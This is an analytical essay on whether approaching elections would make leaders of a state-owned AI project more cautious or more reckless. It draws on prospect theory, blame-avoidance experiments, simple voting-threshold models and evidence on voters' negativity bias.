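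Another reason to expect risk-taking comes from psychology. In the 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

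The two versions describe the same programmes, each of which saves 200 people on average. Yet most people choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians the disease question and found the same pattern.

Tversky and Kahneman explained such choices with *prospect theory*. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have. They tend to avoid gambles when choosing between gains and accept them when choosing between losses, and the risk-taking view relies on this tendency. The theory also includes a dislike of losses much like Weaver's negativity bias, which the caution view relies on. So the theory could support either view, depending on the leader's reference point.

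Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, studied how members of the Dutch parliament make risky choices. They used standard choices with rewards and hypothetical political decisions written for the study. The politicians departed from strict calculation in the direction prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. When a decision involved both votes and policy, votes seemed to matter more in setting the reference point.

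If that is true of leaders generally, a prime minister who was losing votes might take risks with an AI project even if the laboratory was on schedule and the country was ahead of its rivals, because the prime minister would still see the situation as a loss. A prime minister whose party was gaining votes might be careful even with a project that was in trouble. Opinion polls would then affect a leader's appetite for risk more than public argument about the technology did.

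Defenders of the caution view can reasonably reply that the disease experiments differ from a decision about releasing an AI model. In the experiments, the disease is coming whatever the politician does, and people will probably die under either programme. A government deciding whether to release a model can usually take the safe option of waiting, and nobody is certain to die as a result. The comparison is closer if leaders believe that a hostile country is about to gain a decisive advantage, because waiting then looks like a certain loss. Linde and Vis also found that politicians are less prone to these effects than other people, which suggests that experience or advice may weaken them.

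### An experiment with American local politicians

The most direct test of whether elections encourage risk-taking is Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (2019). They surveyed 440 serving local politicians from across the United States, using a modified version of the disease test. Some politicians read about gains and others about losses. Some also read a version that emphasised accountability by pointing out that the decision was public and could affect the next election.

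Sheffer and Loewen found that politicians who read the reminder were significantly more likely to gamble rather than choose the certain option, the opposite of what the caution view predicts. This effect appeared only among those who intended to seek re-election. As in earlier studies, describing the outcomes as losses also made politicians more willing to take risks.

The difference between the two groups is the most important part of the result because it suggests that politicians with an election ahead of them were thinking about voters. If the reminder had simply made people think harder or feel watched, it should have affected everyone, not only this group. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect because the researchers could not randomly assign who wanted to be re-elected. Politicians who want to stay in office may be more ambitious or competitive, and may have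 reacted differently for that reason.

To explain the result, Sheffer and Loewen point to earlier research in which accountability strengthened people's existing biases. Fear of blame might also explain it. A politician who chooses the certain programme has accepted 400 deaths and cannot deny it, whereas one who chooses the gamble may save everybody and, if it fails, can say that the government tried to save them all. If so, the politicians gambled to avoid blame, and they might be cautious where the safe option did not involve certain deaths, as is usually the case when deciding whether to release an AI model.

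There are other reasons not to rely heavily on this experiment. The choices were hypothetical, so they led to no deaths, press investigations or judgment by voters. Local politicians rarely make decisions that could kill hundreds of people, and the head of a national government has far more advice and far more to lose. The gamble in the disease test also causes no more deaths on average than the certain option, so a politician could prefer it without being reckless. Releasing an unsafe model early, however, could increase the expected number of deaths.

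Sheffer and Loewen's other experiment did not reproduce the effect. They told some of the 139 members of parliament that the disease threatened their own country and that they sat on the health committee voting on the programmes. Others read about a disease in Germany, with no mention of a committee. In the group with more accountability, 53 per cent gambled, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. This doesn't contradict the American result, because the committee version did not mention voters or an election, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. But in the loan experiment by Sheffer and colleagues, an election a month away also did not make politicians keener to continue a disappointing programme. Given both results, the American finding still needs repeating.

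### Blame for falling behind a rival

The remaining argument for risk-taking is that voters may blame a leader for being careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that if the United States merged its leading AI efforts, and Americans accepted the merger in order to beat China, stopping could become politically harder. This could happen even though pooling computing power might give the country a bigger lead over China, and so more time to slow down when its models become dangerous. Forethought tentatively presents this as one of several possibilities, and is unsure whether a single project would increase or reduce racing.

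The argument matters here because voters judge a project by the reason it was founded. A six-month pause at a government laboratory set up to find new medicines is a delay, but if the laboratory was set up to stay ahead of China, opponents can describe the same pause as giving up the lead. If a Chinese company releases a better model during the pause, they can point to a specific date and decision. Falling behind would then be politically dangerous for the same reasons as an accident.

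The "missile gap" of the 1960 US presidential campaign is a precedent. John F. Kennedy accused President Eisenhower's administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Secret photographs from spy planes gave Eisenhower good reason to doubt this, but he did not publish them. Kennedy narrowly defeated Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's administration expanded the American missile force anyway.

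The missile gap shows that an opponent can blame a government for falling behind when it has not, and that secrecy makes the charge hard to answer, though nobody can say whether the issue decided such a close election. Ministers responsible for a state-owned AI project would have the same difficulty. They might know from intelligence reports that a rival's models were weaker, or know that their own laboratory had a better one it had not released, and be unable to reveal either fact during a campaign.

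But Eisenhower largely resisted demands for a much bigger missile programme, so the precedent doesn't show that an incumbent will give in to such pressure. Because he could not stand for a third term, though, he had less to fear from voters than Nixon did, and a leader seeking re-election might have behaved differently.

Defenders of the caution view can also argue that blame for falling behind is easier to escape than blame for an accident. Experts disagree about which country leads in AI and by how much, so a minister can dispute the charge, and may be able to point to a warning from the project's own scientists. A fatal accident leaves much less to dispute. Fear of a rival is also more likely to prevent a long pause than a short delay before an election. Holding a model back for the last two months of a campaign would rarely change which country was ahead, and a minister could call it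 routine testing, but a year-long halt would be much harder to explain.

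## The case that fear of blame moves responsibility but not risk

Supporters of the blame-shifting view doubt that voters will hold a leader responsible if an AI project goes wrong, which is an assumption behind both the caution view and the risk-taking view. A minister who fears blame for an accident can try to prevent it, which usually takes time and money, or can arrange for somebody else to take the blame. If shifting the blame takes less time and money and protects the minister almost as well, fear of blame will change the project's contracts and paperwork more than its safety.

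### Hood's three kinds of strategy

Hood (2011) sorts the ways of avoiding blame into presentational, agency and policy strategies. Presentational strategies change what the public thinks about an event. Officials may try to win the argument, declare the matter closed, change the subject or keep a low profile. In a state-owned AI project, a minister could describe a security breach as a useful test of the defences, or announce a failed training run on budget day. The minister could also classify the safety results so that critics could not cite them, as officials did with much of the record of the US nuclear weapons complex.

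Agency strategies determine who is formally responsible. The government could hire contractors to train the model, ask a board of experts to approve each release, or put the project under an agency with its own director. Massey, a professor of politics, writes in a review of Hood's book that contracts and devolved responsibilities give senior policymakers a "veneer of deniability" when their own decisions about budgets, training and procedures helped cause a disaster. An AI minister could set an impossible deadline, cut the testing budget, and then blame the contractor who missed the fault.

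Policy strategies remove the decision that somebody might be blamed for, or favour whichever option will attract least criticism. For example, the project could adopt a rule of releasing any model that passes a fixed list of tests. If a model then caused harm, everyone involved could say they had followed the procedure, even if engineers had worried about a danger that the tests did not cover. But a procedure can also reduce risk if its standards are strict, so policy strategies fit the blame-shifting view less well than the other two kinds.

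Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, note that officials can adjust how they present events before or after a scandal breaks, but that delegation and fixed procedures deflect blame only if they are in place beforehand. A leader who fears an accident during an election campaign therefore has a reason to appoint the contractors and the board years earlier. Anyone who looked only for project pauses in the last months of a campaign could miss the main effect of that fear.

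### Does delegating a decision shift the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with students in Zurich, who played for real money in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, give 9 each to the first two players and 1 each to the last two, or let the second player choose between these divisions. One of the last two players could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

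First players who chose the unequal division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common as players gained experience, and the punishers did not learn to recognise it as a way to avoid punishment.

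In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die. This protected the player less than delegating to a person did. After an unequal result, first players who had used the die lost an average of 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who had chosen that result directly. So a fixed rule or mechanical procedure may shield a minister less well than delegating to a person would.

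People can take the blame without having had any real power. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that first players who delegated the choice escaped some punishment even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player chose one of those outcomes directly. A minister might therefore get considerable protection from an expert board that could comment on a release but not stop it.

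These games differ greatly from politics, because the players knew exactly who had done what and the harm was deliberate rather than accidental. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, came closer to politics by showing 1,000 people a picture of badly maintained streets. They told one randomly chosen group that local politicians managed the work, another that a unit inside the council did, and a third that a private firm did. They told a fourth group nothing about who was in charge.

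People blamed the politicians more when they heard that politicians managed the work than when they heard nothing about who managed it. They blamed the politicians less when a unit inside the council was in charge than when the politicians were. Hiring a private firm made no clear difference, possibly because people thought the politicians were still responsible for choosing the firm.

Walker, James and colleagues (2024) later repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, including participants in Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out did help politicians avoid blame. *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?* (Lee and Kim, 2024), a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, found that people blamed public bodies less for failures in services provided with a private company than in services the government provided alone. On balance, delegation probably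 reduces blame, but the designers of an AI project could not be sure which form of delegation would reduce it most.

Hood, Jennings and their co-authors question the common assumption that delegation protects ministers when a service fails, based on two real scandals over British school-leaving exams. In Scotland in 2000, nearly 17,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, 1,945 candidates had their grades raised after a dispute over grading standards. In both countries, separate public bodies ran or regulated the exams. Ministers blamed those bodies early on, and the heads of both lost their jobs. Yet ministers in both countries eventually accepted responsibility, and the English education secretary resigned.

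Two exam scandals are limited evidence, but they suggest that delegation protects a minister less when the failure is more serious. A lethal AI accident would be far more serious than a wrong grade. A minister who expected to lose office over one even after appointing a board would still have a reason to prevent it.

### What politicians expect

A leader's behaviour before an accident depends on whether the leader thinks delegation will shift the blame. In *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, Dynes and Fox surveyed elected officials in American towns and cities, 5,370 of whom answered at least part of the questionnaire. The officials read about a city councillor, Mr Jones, who faced re-election in three months and had to handle a plan to build shops on a green space. Jones could have the council vote on the plan before the election. In some versions he could instead leave the decision to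 the zoning commission, and in others he could postpone it until after the election.

When voters were split 51 to 49 over the plan, 66 per cent of officials chose to delegate or postpone, compared with 59 per cent when one side had 80 per cent support. The answers were almost the same whether Dynes and Fox asked what would best help Jones win or what he would probably do. In a smaller group of about 450 officials, 83 per cent said they had seen colleagues delay or delegate a difficult decision to avoid taking a stand or being blamed.

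This also lends some support to the caution view, because 62 per cent of the officials who could postpone the evenly contested decision did so. One who disagreed wrote that avoiding hard choices near an election was "cowardly, and obvious". Postponing the decision on the shops left the green space as it was, but postponing a decision about an AI project could let a dangerous training run continue.

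The officials also thought that Jones would get less credit if he delegated the decision. On a scale from −10 to 10, they expected a voter who wanted to keep the green space to move 4.9 points towards Jones if he voted to keep it, and 5.0 points away if he voted for the shops. If the commission made the decision, they expected the voter to move 0.8 points towards him if it kept the green space, and 2.5 points away if it chose the shops. They therefore expected delegation to halve the blame but remove most of the credit, which is the opposite of what Dynes and Fox had predicted.

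If voters on the other side reacted in the same way, Jones would lose more support overall by delegating than by voting openly. Officials may still have favoured delegation because, as Dynes and Fox suggest, people who lose from a decision look harder for somebody to blame than winners look for somebody to thank. Some officials may have trusted the commission. In another group, 66 per cent agreed that Jones had involved the commission because of its experience, though 76 per cent agreed that he had wanted to avoid taking a stand.

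A leader who expected an AI project to succeed would have a reason to keep control of it, because a board that was blamed for accidents might also get the credit for breakthroughs. Leaders would be most inclined to delegate control when they thought the project was likely to go wrong.

### When a machine makes the mistake

Officials in charge of an AI project could also blame the model. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an experiment in which 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. For some, the agent was another person. For others, it was an algorithm set to have the same error rate as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units.

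The people affected gave choosers an average of 8.5 units when they relied on their own work and failed, but 13 units when they relied on the algorithm and it failed. Delegating to another person who failed made almost no difference, with 8.3 units compared with 7.3 for failing alone. Using an algorithm therefore protected choosers when it failed, without the loss of credit for success that the American officials expected from delegation.

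This appears to conflict with the Zurich experiment, in which people were an effective shield against blame. The results probably differ because the second player in Zurich deliberately chose to profit at others' expense, whereas the human agent in Germany made an honest mistake. Most accidents in an AI laboratory would be honest mistakes. Contractors might therefore protect a minister less than the Zurich results suggest, and the model itself might protect the minister more.

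In the German study, though, the effect of using an algorithm is only just statistically significant, and only small sums were at stake. Participants also didn't build the algorithm. If a government had trained the model that failed, voters could reasonably blame the government for the model's faults as well as for the decision to use it.

Later research suggests that voters may not readily accept the excuse that an AI system was too complicated to understand. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom about the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of its efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Both trust and the feeling of control fell sharply when the descriptions emphasised that officials could not understand the system, that the government could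 not easily stop depending on it, or that citizens could not challenge it. They did not ask whom people would blame after an accident. Still, a minister who said nobody could have understood the model might escape some blame for the accident but lose trust for having relied on it.

Ministers could also blame the employee who was supposed to watch the model. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to supervise an algorithm's decisions. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably, partly because they trust the algorithm too much. He argues that such policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility down to the operator.

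In an AI project, the operator might be a night-shift employee who has to approve hundreds of actions by an autonomous model. If the employee approved a harmful one, the leadership could blame the employee, citing the signature and a breach of procedure, even though the decision to let one person supervise so many actions mattered more. Green's cases mostly involve officials such as judges and welfare workers, who see one recommendation at a time, and supervising a frontier model would probably be harder.

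Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any human supervision works. The agency would then need approval, after public review, before it could use the algorithm. This would put the leadership's reasoning on record, which a leader who wanted to avoid blame would try to prevent.

### Tests that leaders would rather not order

Fear of blame could make a project more dangerous by discouraging its leaders from finding out about risks. Hood and his co-authors expected officials in a scandal to deny first that there was a problem, then to admit the problem but deny responsibility, and to accept responsibility only when nothing else would work. Ministers in the exam scandals roughly followed this order. A written warning from the project's own testers would make it much harder for leaders to deny that there was a problem.

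Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and a test would certainly find it. If the test finds the fault, the leader must pause the project and will lose 3 percentage points of the vote. If the leader releases a faulty model without testing it, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster before the election, and the leader would lose 10 points if it happened. The expected loss is 0.3 points with the test (0.1 × 3) and 0.2 points without it (0.1 × 0.2 × 10). A leader who cared only about votes would skip the test, even though testing would prevent the disaster.

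The leader would order the test if voters punished ignorance more severely. If the leader stood to lose 20 points after a disaster with an untested model, skipping the test would lose 0.4 points on average. A legislature could help make the punishment more severe by requiring particular tests, because opponents could then point to a broken rule after an accident. Letting outside experts run the tests without the minister's permission would help even more.

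Demands for openness might not be enough to reduce risk. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied six British systems for regulating risks, half of which faced strong pressure to become more transparent. The organisations in those systems responded in various ways, but part of the overall pattern was an effort to prevent blame. If the law required an AI project to publish every test result, its managers might order fewer tests or ask vaguer questions.

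Some evidence suggests that politicians overestimate the danger of admitting a problem. In the English exam scandal, newspapers blamed the government more the day after each of two attempts at outright rebuttal. Four of the five responses followed by less blame included an apology or a practical remedy, although no response made a measurable difference in Scotland. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. A leader who believed this would fear a bad test result less. But even a leader who handles blame for an accident well is worse off than one who never faces the question, so this belief would not always be a reason to order the test.

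### Several governments, several culprits

If several governments shared a project, each could blame the others. The economist Roland Vaubel made a similar argument in 1986 about the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble. As Bartling and Fischbacher recount, he argued that borrowing governments could blame the fund for unpopular loan conditions, and lending governments could let it absorb the resulting resentment.

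Political scientists have studied such disputes most closely in the European Union. Feier and colleagues cite work by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl on the frequent blame games over how the EU makes and carries out its policies. For example, when deliveries of jointly purchased Covid-19 vaccines fell short in early 2021, national politicians criticised the European Commission, and the Commission blamed the manufacturer AstraZeneca, which argued that its contract required only its best efforts. Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, attacked how a committee of national officials had shared out the doses, although one of its leading members was Austrian.

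The governments bought the vaccines together partly to avoid competing with one another, but doing so also made it harder for voters to tell who was responsible when the purchase disappointed them. The secrecy around an AI project would make this even harder.

The voting rules would affect how far blame spread. Under MacAskill's rules for an international project, an American president would find it hard to blame the allies for a reckless training run, because the United States could approve one alone. After a harmful deployment, the president could say that the allies had voted for it, and each ally could say that its own vote had made no difference. The allies' excuse would be weaker, though, because any of them could have used a kill switch to stop the model.

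Shared control could also make the project more cautious, because any ally that feared blame at home could vote against a deployment. But one small country's vote wouldn't stop the deployment. Its prime minister could vote no and tell voters so, and the risk would be the same.

### When delegation makes a project safer

The strongest evidence against the blame-shifting view comes from Bartling and Fischbacher's own experiment. When players could delegate, 20 per cent of groups ended with the equal division if nobody could punish them, and 61 per cent did if somebody could. The figure was almost the same, 63 per cent, when punishment was possible but delegation was not. With punishment possible, delegation moved the blame without making the outcome noticeably worse, because the second player now had a reason to fear punishment. About 60 per cent of second players who had to decide chose the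 equal division.

Each version had only about 35 groups, so small differences mean little. But the result suggests that delegation does more than shift blame only when the person who inherits the blame can also prevent the harm. An AI safety board that could refuse a release would have much the same reasons for caution as an FDA drug reviewer. A board that could only advise would be closer to Oexl's intermediary, who took the blame but could not change the outcome.

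Hood himself does not think blame avoidance is always harmful. *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz's review of Hood's book of the same name, describes Hood's example of an agency director who responds to a failure by handing some responsibilities to an advisory board. The director may want to deflect future blame, but the board may still improve the agency's work. Massey adds that fear of blame discourages people from bending health and safety rules. The contractors and engineers in an AI project might be more careful if they knew the minister would blame them.

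That would help only if they had the time, money and authority to act on their fears. A minister who wanted only to avoid blame would have little reason to provide these. After an accident, a powerless board might attract almost as much blame as a powerful one, and it couldn't embarrass the government by refusing a release during a campaign. The legislature would probably have to give the board its powers, its own testing staff and protection from dismissal when it founded the project. It could allow the minister to overrule the board, but only in a signed and published order, so that the minister would take the blame if the decision went wrong.

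## When an approaching election should increase or reduce caution

Whether an approaching election makes a leader more careful depends on a few quantities, and the three views mostly disagree about how large those are. A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate where they differ.

Suppose a leader must decide, some months before an election, whether to release a new AI model or pause. With probability *s*, the release leads to a success that voters notice before the vote, and the leader gains *G* percentage points. With probability *d*, it leads to a visible disaster before the vote, and the government loses λ*G* points, where λ (lambda) is how many times as heavily voters weigh the disaster as the success. The leader bears only a share *a* of that loss, because contractors, officials or allies may take the rest of the blame. A leader who pauses is certain to lose *C* points.

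Going ahead changes the leader's vote by *sG* − *daλG* on average, and pausing changes it by −*C*. A leader who counts votes therefore goes ahead if

*d* < (*sG* + *C*) / (*aλG*)

The right-hand side is a threshold, the highest risk of disaster that the leader will accept. Let *G* be 1, *s* be 0.3 and λ be 3. *Negative Voters* (Lockwood and Rockey, 2020) cites a Danish estimate for voters' reactions to the economy that is in line with this value of λ. If a pause carries no penalty and the leader bears all the blame, the threshold is 0.3/3, or 10 per cent. If a pause carries a penalty of half a point, the threshold rises to 0.8/3, about 27 per cent. If the leader can also pass on half the blame, the threshold is 0.8/1.5, about 53 per cent, and the leader would release a model that was slightly more likely than not to cause a disaster.

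People who expect elections to increase caution assume something close to the 10 per cent case, or a stricter one. If the chance that voters notice a success before the vote is only 5 per cent, the threshold falls below 2 per cent. People who expect elections to encourage risk think that *C* is large, because voters will punish a leader who falls behind a rival. On the blame-shifting view, *a* is small, so the prospect of a disaster hardly affects the leader's decision. The loss from a pause has a surprisingly large effect because it is certain, whereas the success might never come. In this example, losing half a point for certain outweighs a 30 per cent chance of gaining a whole point.

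### Whether voters would punish a pause

How much a pause hurts a government at the polls depends partly on whether voters later decide it was unnecessary. *To Act or not to Act* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an incumbent who can pay to prevent a possible disaster and who wants only to be re-elected. An incumbent who does nothing loses office if the disaster strikes, while one who takes precautions loses only if voters find out that no disaster was coming. If they never find out, they assume the incumbent had good reason to act.

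Let *p* be the chance of a disaster and *y* the chance that voters never learn whether the precautions were needed. An incumbent who does nothing loses the election with probability *p*, and one who acts loses it with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*). The incumbent therefore acts if *p* is greater than (1 − *y*)/(2 − *y*). This threshold is one half if voters always find out whether the precautions were needed, and it falls to zero if they never do.

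This is encouraging for anyone who wants leaders to pause AI projects, because voters would rarely learn what an unreleased model would have done. If *y* were 0.8, a leader would pause whenever the risk was above about 17 per cent. But if a rival released a similar model without any harm, voters would have evidence that the pause had been a waste. Competition could therefore make a pause politically damaging even if voters did not care which country was ahead. Fishman and Klunover also found that the rule may fail if voters already dislike costly precautions.

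The result is less encouraging when voters look ahead and ask what a decision reveals about the incumbent's competence. In the model, a competent incumbent knows the true risk and an incompetent one knows only the average risk, so the incompetent one always makes the same choice. If competent incumbents varied their choice with the risk, that fixed choice would look like a sign of incompetence, and voters would remove anyone who made it. Both types therefore either always act or never act, whatever the danger. A minister with alarming test results might ignore them for this reason. The result depends on voters removing an incumbent who seems even slightly less competent than the challenger, and real voters are probably less exacting.

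### When the harm would appear

Only harm that appears before polling day can lose the leader votes in that election. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the year after its release, with the risk spread evenly over the months, and that a successful launch would impress voters at once. A leader who would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of a disaster before the vote would not release the model a year before the election. Three months before the election, that chance is only 5 per cent, so the same leader would release it, although the danger to the public has not changed. If the disaster would instead happen within days of release, the chance of it happening before the vote would stay at 20 per cent until almost the last week of the campaign, so the leader would wait.

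How soon the benefits would appear also matters. If a success would take as long to appear as a disaster, both become less likely to affect the vote as the election approaches. These two changes cancel out and the leader's decision stays the same, unless pausing would lose votes immediately. In that case, going ahead becomes more attractive as the election nears. An election therefore makes a leader more careful mainly when the harm would appear sooner than the benefits.

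Marinov, Nomikos and Robbins (2015), in *Does Electoral Proximity Affect Security Policy?*, proposed much the same rule for military policy, that leaders nearing an election should hold back from policies whose drawbacks come first and favour those whose benefits come first. They tested the first half on 50 countries that contributed troops to the war in Afghanistan, where soldiers' deaths were visible at once and any improvement in security took years. Across 157 elections between 2001 and 2011, the pace of troop contributions fell by about 10 per cent on average in the year before a vote. The fall was about 15 per cent for countries that had lost soldiers, while countries that had lost none showed no clear change.

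That difference suggests that leaders were trying to avoid deaths during the election campaign. The evidence is fairly strong because the war rarely affected when countries held elections. The estimates became less precise when Marinov and colleagues controlled for other changes over time, but their direction stayed the same.

Chinese coal mines offer a case closer to industrial safety. Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013), in *The impact of political cycle*, examined monthly accident figures by province from 2000 to 2010. Accidents and casualties were significantly lower during the annual meetings of provincial legislatures, when officials most wanted to avoid unrest. According to Nie and colleagues, governments concentrated on economic growth the rest of the year. No voters were involved, and officials may also have concealed more accidents during the meetings. But a mine explosion is immediate and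 hard to explain away, so officials should take more care to prevent one around a political deadline.

An approaching election can lead officials to delay action when the harm from waiting builds slowly, as it does with failing insurance companies. An American state insurance commissioner who takes over a failing insurer creates bad news immediately, while the losses of an insurer left alone grow out of sight. *Do elections delay regulatory action?* examined about 3,200 insurers and 300 state elections over 21 years, and found that intervention was 78 per cent less likely in the year before an election. In Temple University's *How election cycles affect insurance* (2018), Grace, who worked on the research, explains that commissioners postpone formal action until after the vote because a failure could raise questions about their competence. The delay makes the failure more expensive for policyholders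 and taxpayers.

Halting an AI training run would resemble intervening in a failing insurer, because both would make a hidden problem public during the campaign. A minister might therefore postpone a risky release but let a risky training run continue.

The effect on regulators also seems to depend on who controls them. Del Angel and Richardson (2022), in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, studied an early twentieth-century reform that put previously independent bank regulators under state governors. Afterwards, fewer of the banks under a governor's authority failed during campaigns for governor. There was no such drop during campaigns for other offices or among banks with national charters. Under public ownership, people who answer to a candidate would similarly make decisions about an AI model, unless the law gave those decisions to an independent body.

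Leaders can change the substance of a decision as well as its timing. Payne's *War on the Ballot* describes how American presidents adjusted their conduct of the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq to the electoral calendar. A president who wants to escalate but fears how voters will react will delay if possible, and otherwise choose a smaller or less conspicuous escalation. One who prefers restraint but thinks voters want toughness may escalate further than military advice supports. An AI minister could likewise release a model quietly to a few government agencies before an election, or bring forward a launch because voters seemed worried about China. Payne argues that midterm elections matter too, since a president who loses support in Congress finds it harder to govern and to win a second term.

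### Leaders who are ahead and leaders who are behind

The threshold formula assumes every vote is worth the same to the leader. A leader who cares only about winning will judge the same release differently depending on the polls. Suppose a release adds 3 points to the leader's lead with probability 0.2, takes away 6 points with probability 0.1, and otherwise changes nothing. On average it gains nothing (0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 0), so a leader who valued every vote equally would have no reason to prefer it to waiting. But it can still raise or lower the leader's chance of winning, depending on the current lead.

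| Position before the decision | Chance of winning by waiting | Chance of winning by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points ahead | 100% | 100% |
| 2 points ahead | 100% | 90% |
| 2 points behind | 0% | 20% |
| 4 points behind | 0% | 0% |

A leader who is 2 points ahead should wait, and one who is 2 points behind should gamble for resurrection. A leader who is 7 points ahead would win even after the disaster, and one who is 4 points behind would lose even after the success. Electoral pressure therefore affects the decision mainly in close races. Polls are never this exact, so the real differences would be less sharp, but a leader who is far ahead has less electoral reason to be careful than one with a narrow lead.

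Bils and Izzo (2025), in *Policy gambles and valence in elections*, show that the pattern can reverse. In their model, the incumbent cares about policy as well as winning, and voters learn from experience which policies suit them. A trailing incumbent needs to give voters new information in order to win, but sometimes chooses a safer policy than they would without an election. A larger advantage can lead an incumbent to gamble more, and how much it does so depends on how uncertain voters are about the candidates' personal qualities, such as competence. A president who sincerely believed in racing to build powerful AI, and was popular enough to risk a failure, could behave similarly.

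Evidence from American governors suggests that electoral position has only a modest effect. Bernecker and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation, about 9 points, in a governor's last winning margin reduced welfare experiments by roughly 10 per cent of a standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in past welfare spending, their measure of how much a successful reform might save, raised experiments by 73 per cent of a standard deviation. If AI is similar, what leaders expect to gain from a model may matter more than their electoral position.

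Payne's account also fits poorly with the idea that trailing leaders gamble just before a vote. He argues that presidents usually leave military gambles until after the election, even when success would be very popular, because starting early in a term gives the gamble time to work or voters time to forget it. But that reasoning suits a president who expects another term, since one who is about to lose cannot count on a later chance.

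### The ceiling on blame

A leader who is 2 points ahead would be defeated by a scandal that loses 6 points or a catastrophe that loses 30, and voters have no heavier penalty than defeat. In a study of homelessness policy, Foster and Warren describe the value of office to a politician as "fixed and limited", and conclude that the threat of removal is too weak to make politicians put enough effort into a difficult problem. The same limit applies to dangerous decisions, because once a failure is bad enough to lose the election, a leader has little more electoral reason to avoid a worse one.

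A vote-seeking leader may choose the more dangerous of two projects. Suppose one has a 10 per cent chance of leaking private medical records, which would cost the leader 6 points, and the other has a 5 per cent chance of helping terrorists to kill thousands of people. If the leader is 2 points ahead, either event would lose the election, so the leader wins 90 per cent of the time with the first project and 95 per cent with the second. A leader who fears losing office would therefore choose the second, although its expected harm is far greater. A 1 per cent risk would deter the leader even less, however many people it could kill.

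The limit is weaker than the example suggests, because leaders also care about their consciences, their parties, their place in history and their own safety. The public is also more likely to learn of a catastrophe than a scandal, and leaders would probably find it harder to shift the blame. These considerations make defeat more certain or add to what the leader would lose, but most would apply just as much if no election were due.

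One remedy would be a penalty beyond losing office. Follert (2023) proposes making politicians legally liable for their decisions, with a "political judgment rule" inspired by company law, which generally protects directors who made an informed decision in good faith. The aim is to prevent bad decisions without punishing bad luck, so courts would look at how a politician reached the decision. An AI minister who had ignored the project's safety tests would then have to fear legal liability as well as defeat, though liability could also discourage ministers from ordering tests.

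### The facts that decide the matter

For a real project, the effect of an approaching election depends on the answers to these questions:

- How much more heavily do voters weigh a disaster than a success? With a free pause and no way to shift blame, the threshold in the first example is 30 per cent if they weigh the two equally, and 5 per cent if a disaster counts six times as much.
- Would voters punish a pause? If it cost as much as a success would gain, the threshold would be about 43 per cent even for a leader who bore all the blame.
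- Can the leader make somebody else answer for a disaster? Halving the leader's share of the blame doubles the risk that the leader will accept.
- Would the harm appear before the vote, and sooner than the benefits? Cyberattacks might, while the theft of a model by a foreign government might stay secret for years.
- Is the race close, and does the leader know who is ahead? An overconfident leader who is actually behind will see no need to gamble.
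- How likely does the leader think a disaster is? One who puts the chance at 1 per cent goes ahead in every version of the first example, whatever the true risk.

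## Do voters punish failure more than they reward success?

The view that elections would make a state-owned project more cautious assumes that voters react more strongly to a failure than to an equal success. Researchers have tested this mainly on the economy, because they can compare decades of unemployment and growth figures with polls and election results. Votes held soon after an accident at a government laboratory would be a better test, but there have been very few.

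### Rising and falling economies

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the United States. John Mueller found in 1970 that presidents became less popular when the economy worsened but did not become more popular when it improved. In *Voter Response to Short-Run Economic Conditions* (1975), Bloom and Price also reported that falling incomes hurt the president's party in elections more than rising incomes helped it.

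In *The Grievance Asymmetry Revisited*, Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam (1997) analysed the economic voting of 17,100 Danes between 1986 and 1992. The Danes reacted about three times as strongly when the economy deteriorated as when it improved.

A bias of that size could explain why governments tend to lose support over time. *The Cost of Ruling* (Nannestad and Paldam, 1999) estimates that governments in established democracies lose an average of about 2¼ per cent of the vote over a normal term. If a bad year loses a government 3 points and a good year gains it 1, two years of each leave it 4 points down, even if the economy is no worse than when it took office. But there are other explanations, such as the theory that every decision a government takes annoys a different minority.

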